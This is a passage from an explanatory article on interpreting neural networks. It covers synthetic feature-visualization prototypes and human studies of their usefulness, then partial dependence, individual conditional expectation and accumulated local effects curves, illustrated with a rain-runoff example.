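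Even with a diffusion model, images that produce stronger responses differ more from the model's usual output. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the guided images as a group differed from images generated without guidance. On their scale, the difference was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and 64.7 at 16.2, compared with 0.3 between two unguided sets.

### Features inside a diffusion model

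In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualise units inside a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the generator is itself the network under study. They use gradient ascent to adjust the model's compressed version of an image until it strongly activates one unit, at a stage of denoising where that unit is often active. Each search starts from an image that the model generates with the same unit artificially amplified. Penalties keep the compressed values in the range that the decoder normally receives.

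One study compared single channels of one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. The prototype for one autoencoder feature showed diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right. The dataset images that activated this feature shared the diagonal composition but no object or texture, so a person looking only at those images could easily have missed it. The prototype for a single channel showed a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur. Both prototypes produced activations well above normal. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, against a usual maximum of 3 to 4, and the channel reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5.

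In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's comparison, every search without the amplified starting image ended in noise, so the starting image may have supplied the content of the results. It probably did not for the diagonal feature, whose starting images showed no consistent diagonal. Another feature produced human figures at two stages of denoising, but at a third it produced only plain images that resembled the starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all these results by eye, for one layer of one model, and present only selected cases.

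### What the generator adds

A realistic detail in a prototype may come from the generator rather than the network under study. Nguyen and colleagues warn in the survey that a powerful prior increases this risk. For example, the prototype for "lawn mower" in the 2016 article contains grass. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit responds to grass. But their generator was trained on photographs, in which mowers usually stand on grass, so the generator could have added it.

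They did test the general worry that the generator might hide what a network has learned. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third. With the same generator as before, the prototypes for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. The generator had learned to reconstruct ordinary photographs, so these oddities must have come from the networks. This is good evidence that the generator can pass on what a network has learned, even when it is unnatural, but it does not settle whether the unit for "lawn mower" needs the grass to respond.

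One check is to change the generator. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed. They conclude that users should interpret such images relative to the chosen prior. Neither score measures whether the same concept appeared under both generators, which a user would most want to know.

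A user can also leave the generator out. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) compares images of the same unit made with and without a face generator, and finds that they support each other. It also describes an experiment in which damage to a filter eventually left the search unable to move away from the generator's prior. With a face generator, even a unit that detects nothing could therefore presumably produce a believable face, so it helps to look at what the generator produces when no unit guides it.

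A more direct check is to remove the detail and measure the response again. For the lawn mower, the user could replace the grass with paving and measure how far the activation falls, then replace another area of the same size for comparison. A blank grey patch would work poorly because it makes the input unrealistic. Nguyen and colleagues describe a check like this in the survey. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

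Removing a feature from a prototype can show whether it came from the network or the generator. Suppose that a network predicts runoff from rain and ignores its input for cloud cover, and that a generator has learned from weather records that heavy rain comes with thick cloud. The prototype will have both heavy rain and thick cloud. Setting the cloud to zero leaves the predicted runoff unchanged, so the cloud came from the generator. Rainy days are indeed cloudy, but the evidence for that comes from the weather records, not the runoff network.

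## How far a synthetic prototype reveals what the network does

Removing the grass from a picture of a lawn mower tests one detail of one prototype. For a broader test, researchers can show people a unit's prototypes and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to other images. If the prototypes reveal what the unit detects, people should predict better with them than without.

### Choosing between two photographs

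Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on the image classifier Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). Each unit was a channel, with its activation averaged over all positions in the image. In every trial, the participant saw two photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. In some trials, nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating synthetic prototypes, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, appeared beside the pair as references. In others, the references were photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. Some trials had no references.

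Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with prototypes and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with prototypes. Without references, they did little better than chance.

In a second experiment, 23 people saw the same layout of reference images and answered correctly 72% of the time with prototypes and 91% with photographs. Articles often print only one prototype per unit, so Borowski and colleagues also tried a single strongly activating image. Accuracy was then 64% with a prototype and 73% with a photograph. Participants who knew about such networks did no better than those who didn't. In the main experiment, accuracy also differed little between randomly chosen channels and channels whose prototypes seemed especially easy to interpret. That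 weakens the suspicion that the prototypes chosen for publication are unusually informative, though an experiment with ten people could have missed a modest difference.

Photographs have an obvious advantage in this task, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. This is a good answer for a hydrologist who will only run a network on real weather, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know how the network might fail on inputs absent from any record, because the experiment didn't test them.

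The task was also deliberately easy. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical score. Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised when participants found the right image, so it is also not obvious how people did it.

### Covering part of a photograph

One argument for synthetic prototypes is that a prototype built from noise, unlike a photograph, should contain only what raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* states, "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations."

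Someone who knows the cause of a response should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore took photographs that strongly activated a unit of Inception V1 and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with its average colour. They made two versions of each photograph, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit more. Fifty crowd workers saw each type of reference image, and the two lead researchers did all the trials themselves to estimate how well a person could do:

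| Reference images | Crowd workers | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine prototypes | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four prototypes | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an article about research on the inner workings of AI models, defines the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. By that measure, the prototypes and the photographs each had a utility of 7 percentage points for the crowd workers. A rule that ignored the unit and always chose the version in which the main object was less covered scored 63%, only 4 points below the score with prototypes.

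Another measure in *Understanding AI from the Inside* is whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way. Zimmermann and colleagues had calculated something similar for their participants' choices, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no references and 0.14 among those who saw prototypes. So the prototypes made people slightly more accurate but their choices less alike, presumably because they saw different things in the same pictures. Readers of a scientific article may well see different things in a printed prototype too.

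The occlusion experiment used squares of a fixed size, which can't exactly cover a feature such as a dog's eye, and the two versions of a photograph sometimes differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Prototypes showed no advantage in this experiment, but they might in a test with more precise changes to the image.

### Newer and larger networks

Inception V1 is an old network, and a newer one might have units that are easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task for nine networks, including Inception V1. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

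Accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks when the references were photographs. Prototypes helped less in every network for which the researchers made them. They made none for the two vision transformers, a newer design. They knew of no generally accepted method for doing so, and they thought one step of a published method was hard to justify. Larger networks and larger training sets did not lead to better predictions. With prototypes, accuracy tended to be lower for the networks that classified images better.

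Some of that decline may come from the search rather than the networks, because researchers had developed the search's settings mainly on Inception V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two settings for each network, the number of steps and the strength of a term that makes a unit's prototypes differ from one another, but they could not revisit every choice.

One version of the network ResNet-50 was trained to resist *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that fool a classifier. Its prototypes helped people considerably more than the ordinary version's did, which fits the idea that such training leaves fewer speckle patterns for gradient ascent to use. Photographs were still far more helpful.

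The scores of about 80% also depended on using photographs that produced extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues report that accuracy dropped sharply when the activations were less extreme.

All these experiments used prototypes made by gradient ascent with penalties and random transformations. Prototypes from a diffusion model might do better, but Zhou and colleagues asked their raters only to score how clear the images were, not to predict activations.

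### Do prototypes and photographs activate the same units?

Even if people can correctly predict a unit's response from a prototype, the prototype might not activate the unit in the same way as a photograph does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues compared how prototypes and photographs are processed inside an unmodified Inception V1 network. A prototype for "cat" and a photograph of a cat both activate the output unit for cats. If the prototype contains the features the network uses to recognise real cats, such as paws, the two images should also produce similar activations in earlier layers.

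Geirhos and colleagues chose ten classes at random and made ten prototypes for each. They ran prototypes and photographs through the network and compared the activations in each layer with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the values rather than their size. They then rescaled the results, which amounts to calculating

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{prototype}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}.$$

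Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{different}}$ between photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{prototype}}$ between a prototype and photographs of its own class. The score is 1 if a cat prototype resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a picture of an aeroplane does. For example, correlations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21 in some layer would give a score of 0.1.

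The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise near the end is expected, since the search maximises the output unit directly. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might score as badly as the prototypes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from NINCO, a collection whose classes do not occur in ImageNet. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class had more similar activations than a prototype and an ImageNet photograph of its class. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though prototypes may be much more unfamiliar to the network than any photograph.

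Geirhos and colleagues conclude that prototypes do not explain how networks process natural images, which may be too strong. They compare the individual values in a layer, up to 802,816 of them, so the score probably depends on where things are in the image as well as on what they are. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre, whereas prototypes often have fragments scattered all over. A prototype could contain the right kind of paws in the wrong places and still get a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would help to separate the effect of position from that of content. The result also concerns the output units of a single network, and they accept that others might differ.

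A high score would not prove that a prototype is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a training set in which all cows stand on grass. If a unit responds to grass alone but its prototype shows a realistic cow on grass, the prototype will score well, and the viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Units that real data never activate

A *silent unit* stays at zero for every input in the training set. It contributes nothing to the network's predictions on those inputs, but it can still have a prototype. Suppose that $r + s$, the rain plus the wetness of the soil, never exceeded 1.8 in the runoff records, and that the network contains the unit

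$$\max(0,\; r + s - 1.9).$$

This unit is 0 on every recorded day. A search that maximises the sum inside the ReLU will still reach (1, 1), which is also the prototype of the runoff. A viewer could not tell from that prototype that the unit had never been active. Running a unit on the training records is quick, and is worth doing before trying to interpret its prototype.

Someone who controls a network can also alter it so that its prototypes show something unrelated while its behaviour on real data hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on prototypes.

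### What the highest and lowest values leave open

The runoff function and the product of rain and wetness have the same prototype, although only the runoff function has a threshold. Geirhos and colleagues prove that many other kinds of function have the same problem. Let every input lie between 0 and 1, and let the unit's value $f(x)$ also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the search works perfectly and that the viewer learns not only the best input but also the worst one, together with the unit's value at each:

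$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}).$$

A *decoder* $D$ is any rule for turning this information into a prediction of $f(x)$ for every $x$. It could be a formula or a person's judgement. A decoder with no insight at all can predict the midpoint of $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ everywhere, and it will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the main theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every function $f$ in certain classes, and for every decoder $D$, the same class contains a function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

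$$\sup_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

In words, some function with the same extremes will make the decoder wrong by at least half the range for some input.

The proof uses pairs of functions like these, which have only one input:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x).$$

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
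| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The function $f_1$ is flat and then rises, while $f_2$ rises and then stays flat. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. (A search might also return another point on a flat stretch, but tilting those stretches very slightly would prevent this and change little else.) At $x = 0.5$ the values are 0 and 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions.

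The first function is the runoff when rain and wetness both equal $x$. The second would describe ground where runoff begins with the first drop of rain and reaches its limit halfway up the scale. The two functions have identical prototypes, although a hydrologist would regard the soils they describe as very different.

The result depends on what the viewer already knows about the function:

| Known about the function | Largest error that no decoder can rule out |
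|---|---|
| Nothing | Half the range |
| It is a neural network | Half the range |
| It is a neural network that minimises the expected error on some data | Half the range |
| It consists of linear pieces | Half the range |
| It is monotonic: it only rises or only falls | Half the range |
| It is convex: it never curves downwards | At least a quarter of the range |
| It cannot be steeper than a known limit | Half the range, unless the limit is tight |
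| It is linear, with two or more inputs | Half the range in some cases |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | None |

A steepness limit helps only if it is less than twice the average slope between the two extremes. In the example that average is 1, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a slope of 2 where they rise, so a limit below 2 would exclude both.

A second theorem concerns the easier question of whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. No decoder can guarantee the right answer even to this question for any of the first six rows, except where the function is constant. At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is closer to the minimum and $f_2$ is closer to the maximum.

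Even when a network computes a linear function, its prototype may not show which inputs it uses. Suppose that two networks predict how damp the ground is from rain and sunshine, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first predicts a dampness equal to the rain and ignores the sunshine. The second predicts 1 minus the sunshine and ignores the rain. Both reach their maximum with heavy rain and no sun, and their minimum with no rain and full sun. (If each network also has a tiny weight on the other input, these are the only extremes.) The networks therefore share a plausible prototype, but for a day with both heavy rain and full sun, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

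A size penalty can solve this particular problem. For a linear unit with no limits on its inputs, the penalised prototype is proportional to the weights. If zero stands for average conditions, the prototype would have extra rain and average sunshine for one network, and average rain and less sunshine for the other. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a penalty could make linear functions predictable, but it does not guarantee this for nonlinear functions.

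Geirhos and colleagues expect similar results for sets of strongly activating images from the data, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly near them. The theorem is therefore not an argument for using photographs instead of synthetic prototypes.

### Why people can still predict better than chance

The scores of 72% to 82% in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues are consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that a decoder will tell high values from low ones. A viewer's guesses may happen to suit the units of a particular network, even though they would fail for other functions with the same extremes. The participants also had an easier task than the one in the theorem, because they chose between two images from opposite ends of the range and never had to judge one in the middle.

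The main question is therefore how often training produces units that mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which an ordinary network could easily learn. But even the class of trained networks in their theorem is very broad, because it allows any training data. Someone who looks at prototypes from a photograph classifier knows that it learned from photographs, and may have seen hundreds of its other units. That knowledge could rule out many of the misleading functions. Nobody has worked out how many, and Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, which would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

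The theorem measures error at the worst input, which may be an unrealistic one that a scientist will never encounter. Averaging the error instead does not remove the problem, because the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by 0.5 on average over the whole scale, as well as by 1 in the middle.

### Simpler units may be easier to read

In theory, people should find prototypes more informative when the unit is closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1, using people's scores from Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of nine networks. To estimate how linear each unit was, they started searches from 20 photographs that already activated it strongly and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. A linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so larger angles indicate a less linear unit.

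People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (rank correlation −0.36, *p* = 0.001). Including later steps weakened the correlation. Another measure of linearity, the distance between the search path and a straight line from start to finish, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). Since only one measure correlated with people's scores, and only for the first few steps, the finding could easily fail to hold up in another network. Geirhos and colleagues call it preliminary. They suggest training networks to be more linear and then checking whether people understand the units better, which would be a more direct test.

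### Prototypes as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend prototypes for exploration rather than confirmation, always alongside examples from the data and other methods. In exploration, a prototype only has to suggest something worth testing, which it can do without determining the whole function.

One prototype from Stable Diffusion, for example, has diagonal strokes. A researcher could test whether the feature detects that diagonal by flipping, left to right, the dataset images that activate it most. This reverses the diagonal but leaves the objects and colours unchanged. If the feature does detect the diagonal, its activation should fall.

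For the two kinds of soil, the prototype suggests that rain and wetness increase runoff, but it can't show where the increase begins. The test here is even simpler, since running the network once at $x = 0.5$ is enough to tell $f_1$ from $f_2$. The theorem limits what a viewer can learn from the two extremes alone, but anyone with the network can evaluate it at any number of other points.

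## Response curves for one input at a time

A plot of runoff against rain depends on how wet the user assumes the soil to be, and a real network may have twenty other inputs that also need values. Methods for drawing response curves differ mainly in how they set those values.

### Fixed levels

Ecologists faced this choice in the 1990s, when they began to fit small neural networks to field data. *Application of Neural Networks to Modeling Nonlinear Relationships in Ecology* (Lek et al., 1996) contrasted the networks with multiple regression, which often performs poorly in ecology because the relationships are nonlinear. But networks lack the coefficient that a regression gives for each input. R-bloggers' *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks* credits Lek and colleagues with a substitute, the *profile method*. The user moves one input in steps from its lowest to its highest value while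 holding all the others at a chosen level, for example their minimum. Repeating this with the others at their median and then at their maximum gives a small set of curves.

For the runoff function, $q(r, s) = \max(0,\; r + s - 1)$, the curves for different levels of wetness start to rise at different amounts of rain. They are not parallel, so the effect of rain depends on the wetness, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

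The fixed levels are harder to choose when there are more inputs. Suppose a network predicts the diversity of water beetles in ponds from the water's conductivity, its magnesium content and the pond's depth. Magnesium salts make water more conductive, so magnesium and conductivity usually rise together. A profile that raises conductivity to its maximum while magnesium stays at its minimum describes a pond that may not exist. Moving all the other inputs together also leaves out most combinations, such as deep ponds with little magnesium. Trying every combination is rarely possible, since ten other inputs at three levels each would give 59,049 curves.

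### Individual curves and partial dependence

The data already contain combinations of the other inputs that really occurred. Let $x_i$ be one record and $x_{i,-j}$ all its values except the one for input $j$. The *individual curve* for this record is the network's prediction as input $j$ takes different values $v$ and everything else stays as recorded:

$$c_i(v) = f(v,\; x_{i,-j}).$$

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced plots of these curves under the name "individual conditional expectation", or ICE. The average of the curves is the *partial dependence*:

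$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\; x_{i,-j}).$$

Friedman (2001) proposed the earliest of these curves, the average response, in *Greedy function approximation*, an article about decision trees. The calculation uses only a model's predictions, so it works for any model. The user sets input $j$ to one value in every record, runs the network on the altered records and averages the results, then repeats this for the next value.

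Suppose that the runoff data consist of four days on which rain and wetness happened to be equal: (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.8). Bold type marks the predictions for days that actually occurred:

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curve, s = 0.2 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual curve, s = 0.4 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0.2 |
| Individual curve, s = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | **0.2** | 0.4 |
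| Individual curve, s = 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.6** |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The curve for the driest day stays at zero, while the one for the wettest day rises from $r = 0.2$ with a slope of 1. The partial dependence rises slowly at first and then faster. With many records whose wetness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be $r^2/2$, a smooth curve with no threshold, even though every day has one.

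### Accumulated local effects

Only four of the sixteen combinations in the table ever occurred. The partial dependence at $r = 0.8$ gives the other three days' soil the same weight as the soil that really received that much rain. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid moving records so far from where they were. The calculation has five steps:

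1. Divide the range of input $j$ into $K$ intervals with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$, usually so that each interval holds about the same number of records.
2. For each record in an interval, set the input to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, leave the other inputs alone, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
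5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the records.

Before the last step, the height of the curve at edge $z_k$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{i \text{ in interval } m} \big[ f(z_m,\; x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{m-1},\; x_{i,-j}) \big],$$

where $n_m$ is the number of records in interval $m$.

For the four days, the interval edges are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The interval from 0.2 to 0.4 contains the two driest days, which produce no runoff at either edge. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 contains only the day with $s = 0.6$, and its runoff rises from 0 to 0.2. Between 0.6 and 0.8, runoff for the day with $s = 0.8$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The running totals at the four edges are therefore 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Centring subtracts 0.15 from each, which changes the labels on the vertical axis but not the shape of the curve.

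Using more intervals leaves fewer records in each, which makes the averages noisier, but using fewer, wider intervals moves records further from their real values. Here each of the upper intervals has only one record, at its edge. If there were many days spread evenly along the line $r = s$, the average difference for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 would be 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the totals would be 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

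ALE also takes much less computation. It needs two runs of the model per record, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one run per record for every value on the axis. Apley's largest example uses census data on 30,162 people. With 50 values, a partial dependence curve for these data would take about 1.5 million runs, and an ALE curve about 60,000.

### Three curves, three questions

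A user could also leave the records as they are and average the predictions for days with about the same rain, which Apley calls a marginal plot. For the four days this gives the bold numbers from the earlier table:

| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| ALE, not centred | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Predictions on actual records | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

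Between $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.8$, the three curves rise by 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4, and all three numbers are correct for the same network.

The predictions on actual records show the network's runoff estimates for days with a given amount of rain. These are useful to someone who knows only the rainfall, but they attribute to rain the effect of the wetter soil that came with it. Rain and soil wetness each contribute half of the 0.4. Apley compares this problem to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

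Partial dependence shows the average prediction if every day had received the same rain but kept its own soil wetness. This separates the effect of rain from that of wetness, but it includes unobserved combinations, such as heavy rain on dry soil. Accumulated local effects (ALE) measures how much the prediction changes with a little more rain on days that already had about that much, then adds up these changes. It mostly stays close to the data, but the total may not match the change for any particular day. From $r = 0.2$ to $r = 0.8$, the ALE curve rises by 0.4, while the driest day's own curve rises by 0 and the wettest day's by 0.6.

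Partial dependence and ALE curves have the same shape if the inputs don't interact in the network or if they are independent of each other. A clear difference between the two curves therefore suggests that the network contains an interaction and that the inputs involved are correlated, as long as each interval contains enough records. Plotting both curves takes little more computation than plotting partial dependence alone.

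### Averages that hide an interaction

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of $x_2$ when $x_3$ is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. They fitted boosted trees, and the partial dependence on $x_2$ came out nearly flat, as if $x_2$ had no effect. The curves for individual records formed an X. An ALE curve would be flat too, because the inputs were independent.

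The same thing happened with real patients. Goldstein and colleagues used data from 156 people who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine in a depression trial. They fitted a flexible tree-based model to predict each person's depression score from the treatment and 37 facts about the person. Switching the treatment made no difference to the predicted score on average, but it changed individual predictions by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better outcomes with cognitive therapy for married people and with paroxetine for unmarried people.

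Plotting the individual curves is the simplest remedy, but hundreds of overlapping curves can be hard to read. Goldstein and colleagues suggest shifting them all to start at zero, so that only their changes show. They also plot the slope of each curve. If the slopes at some value of the input differ widely between records, it interacts with another input there.

A plot of slopes doesn't identify the other input. To find it, a user can colour the curves by a second input or average them within subgroups. If we split the four days into dry ($s$ below 0.5) and wet, the two subgroup curves are:

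| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Partial dependence, wet days | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

This makes the role of wetness obvious, but only because someone thought to split by it. With 37 possible variables, a user who tries them all will probably find a striking split by chance. The subgroup averages are also less reliable because each uses less data.

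Goldstein and colleagues propose a check on whether an interaction is in the data or only in the fitted model. They fit a model in which the input of interest does not interact with the other inputs, and use it to simulate 19 new datasets. They then train the original type of model on each dataset, plot the results, and hide the real plot among these 19. A viewer who is only guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real one. In the depression data, the real plot was easy to identify.

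An interaction was much harder to identify in a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The average curve rose steadily with pH. The individual curves mostly rose for wines high in alcohol, but many of those for wines low in alcohol fell at first. Goldstein and colleagues compared the real plot with plots from data without this interaction. One of those was easy to confuse with the real plot, so they concluded that there was only modest evidence that the effect of pH depends on alcohol. The network could have produced crossing curves even if pH had the same effect on every wine.

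### Two inputs at once

When the user already suspects a particular pair of inputs, a surface over both can show their interaction directly. Partial dependence extends to pairs without any change in the method, except that the user now writes two values into every record. The ALE version divides the plane into rectangular cells and measures how much the effect of one input changes across a cell as the other input increases. For the cell between $r_0$ and $r_1$ and between $s_0$ and $s_1$, this is

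$$\big[q(r_1, s_1) - q(r_0, s_1)\big] - \big[q(r_1, s_0) - q(r_0, s_0)\big].$$

In the cell where both inputs run from 0.4 to 0.6, the result is (0.2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 0.2, so rain has more effect at the wet edge than at the dry one. Where both run from 0.6 to 0.8, it is (0.6 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.2) = 0. The interaction occurs only in the cells that the threshold $r + s = 1$ crosses, and beyond the threshold the effects of rain and wetness add up. The computer produces the finished surface by adding up these values cell by cell and subtracting the parts that belong to each input alone.

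A partial dependence surface for two inputs, with 50 values each, takes 2,500 model runs per record, against 4 for ALE. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, which is more than most people will look at. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, and when the inputs are correlated, many of them contain no records. In the runoff example, only the cells on the diagonal contain records, so ALE has nothing to average in the others. Partial dependence would fill in the whole surface, but most of it would be computed from combinations of inputs that never occurred.

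### Correlated inputs

In the runoff example we know the function everywhere, so the twelve unobserved combinations cause no problem, but a trained network could return almost anything for them. Apley tested how much this matters with 200 simulated records in a narrow band around the line $x_1 = x_2$. The outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus a little noise, and the network had ten hidden units. Apley repeated the procedure 50 times with new data.

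In cross-validation, which tests a model on records held back from training, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, close to the theoretical limit of 97.2% set by the noise. Their ALE curves were close to the true straight line for $x_1$ and the true parabola for $x_2$ every time, but many of their partial dependence curves were so inaccurate that Apley considered them of little use. A model can therefore predict real records well and still produce a misleading partial dependence curve. Cross-validation did not reveal the errors here because the held-back records came from the same narrow band as the training records, while partial dependence averaged over the whole square.

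Some inputs are linked by definition. Ahmed and Güneyli (2025), in *MMWSTM-ADRAN+*, built a network to forecast the next day's maximum temperature in Baghdad. Their variables include the day's maximum, minimum and mean temperature, the difference between maximum and minimum, and averages over the past 7 and 30 days. They kept roughly the 30 variables most strongly correlated with the maximum temperature, which favours variables that overlap. Suppose someone computed the partial dependence on today's maximum and set it to 25 °C in every record. A July day with a minimum of 28 °C would then have a maximum below its minimum, and the recorded difference between the two would match neither. ALE makes smaller changes, but even raising the maximum by half a degree contradicts the recorded difference. The user would do better to change the maximum and recalculate everything that depends on it, though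 the resulting curve then belongs to a group of inputs. (In a network with memory, the user must also decide whether to change one day or a whole sequence.)

The problem affects other summaries too. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), when inputs are highly correlated, importance scores that vary an input independently of the others often differ drastically from scores that vary it in line with them. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list highly correlated inputs among the features of engineering problems that standard explanation methods handle poorly. In surrogate modelling, models learn to imitate slow computer simulations, so researchers can often run the simulation for a missing combination of inputs and add the result to the training data, which they can't do with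 field data.

### Showing where the data are

With field data, a user can at least show which parts of a curve the data support. Many plots have small marks along the horizontal axis at the recorded values of the input. These marks reveal gaps in that input but not missing combinations of inputs. In the runoff example, they would appear at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and suggest that the data cover the whole range.

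Goldstein and colleagues instead put a dot on each individual curve at the record's actual input value. They demonstrate this with simulated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never both positive. For records with positive $x_2$, the curves of a random forest rise steeply once $x_1$ passes zero, but that stretch has no dots. For many of the weaker wines, the predicted score fell and then rose again at high pH, but the dots showed that the rising part had no data. Goldstein and colleagues think the network had probably carried over the trend from the stronger wines.

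Dots work only on individual curves, because a point on an average curve doesn't correspond to a single record. A user who prefers an average can cut the curve off where the data end. In the runoff example, the dry-day curve would run only from 0.2 to 0.4 and the wet-day curve only from 0.6 to 0.8. These shortened curves are better supported by the data but cover less than half of the original plot.

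ALE can also mislead when inputs are correlated and interact. Apley considers the function $x_1 x_2$, where both inputs follow the standard normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$. The partial dependence on $x_1$ is 0 everywhere, while the ALE curve is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. If the correlation is positive, $x_2$ tends to be positive when $x_1$ is high, so raising $x_1$ raises the prediction. When $x_1$ is low, $x_2$ is usually negative, so raising $x_1$ lowers the prediction. The parabola describes what happens near the data, but a reader could easily take it to mean that $x_1$ has a curved effect of its own. Apley doubts that either curve means much here without the surface for both inputs.

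ALE also leaves out combinations such as heavy rain on dry soil, which may matter to an engineer preparing for the next storm. An individual curve for a day with dry soil shows the network's predictions for these combinations.

### ALE in a survival model

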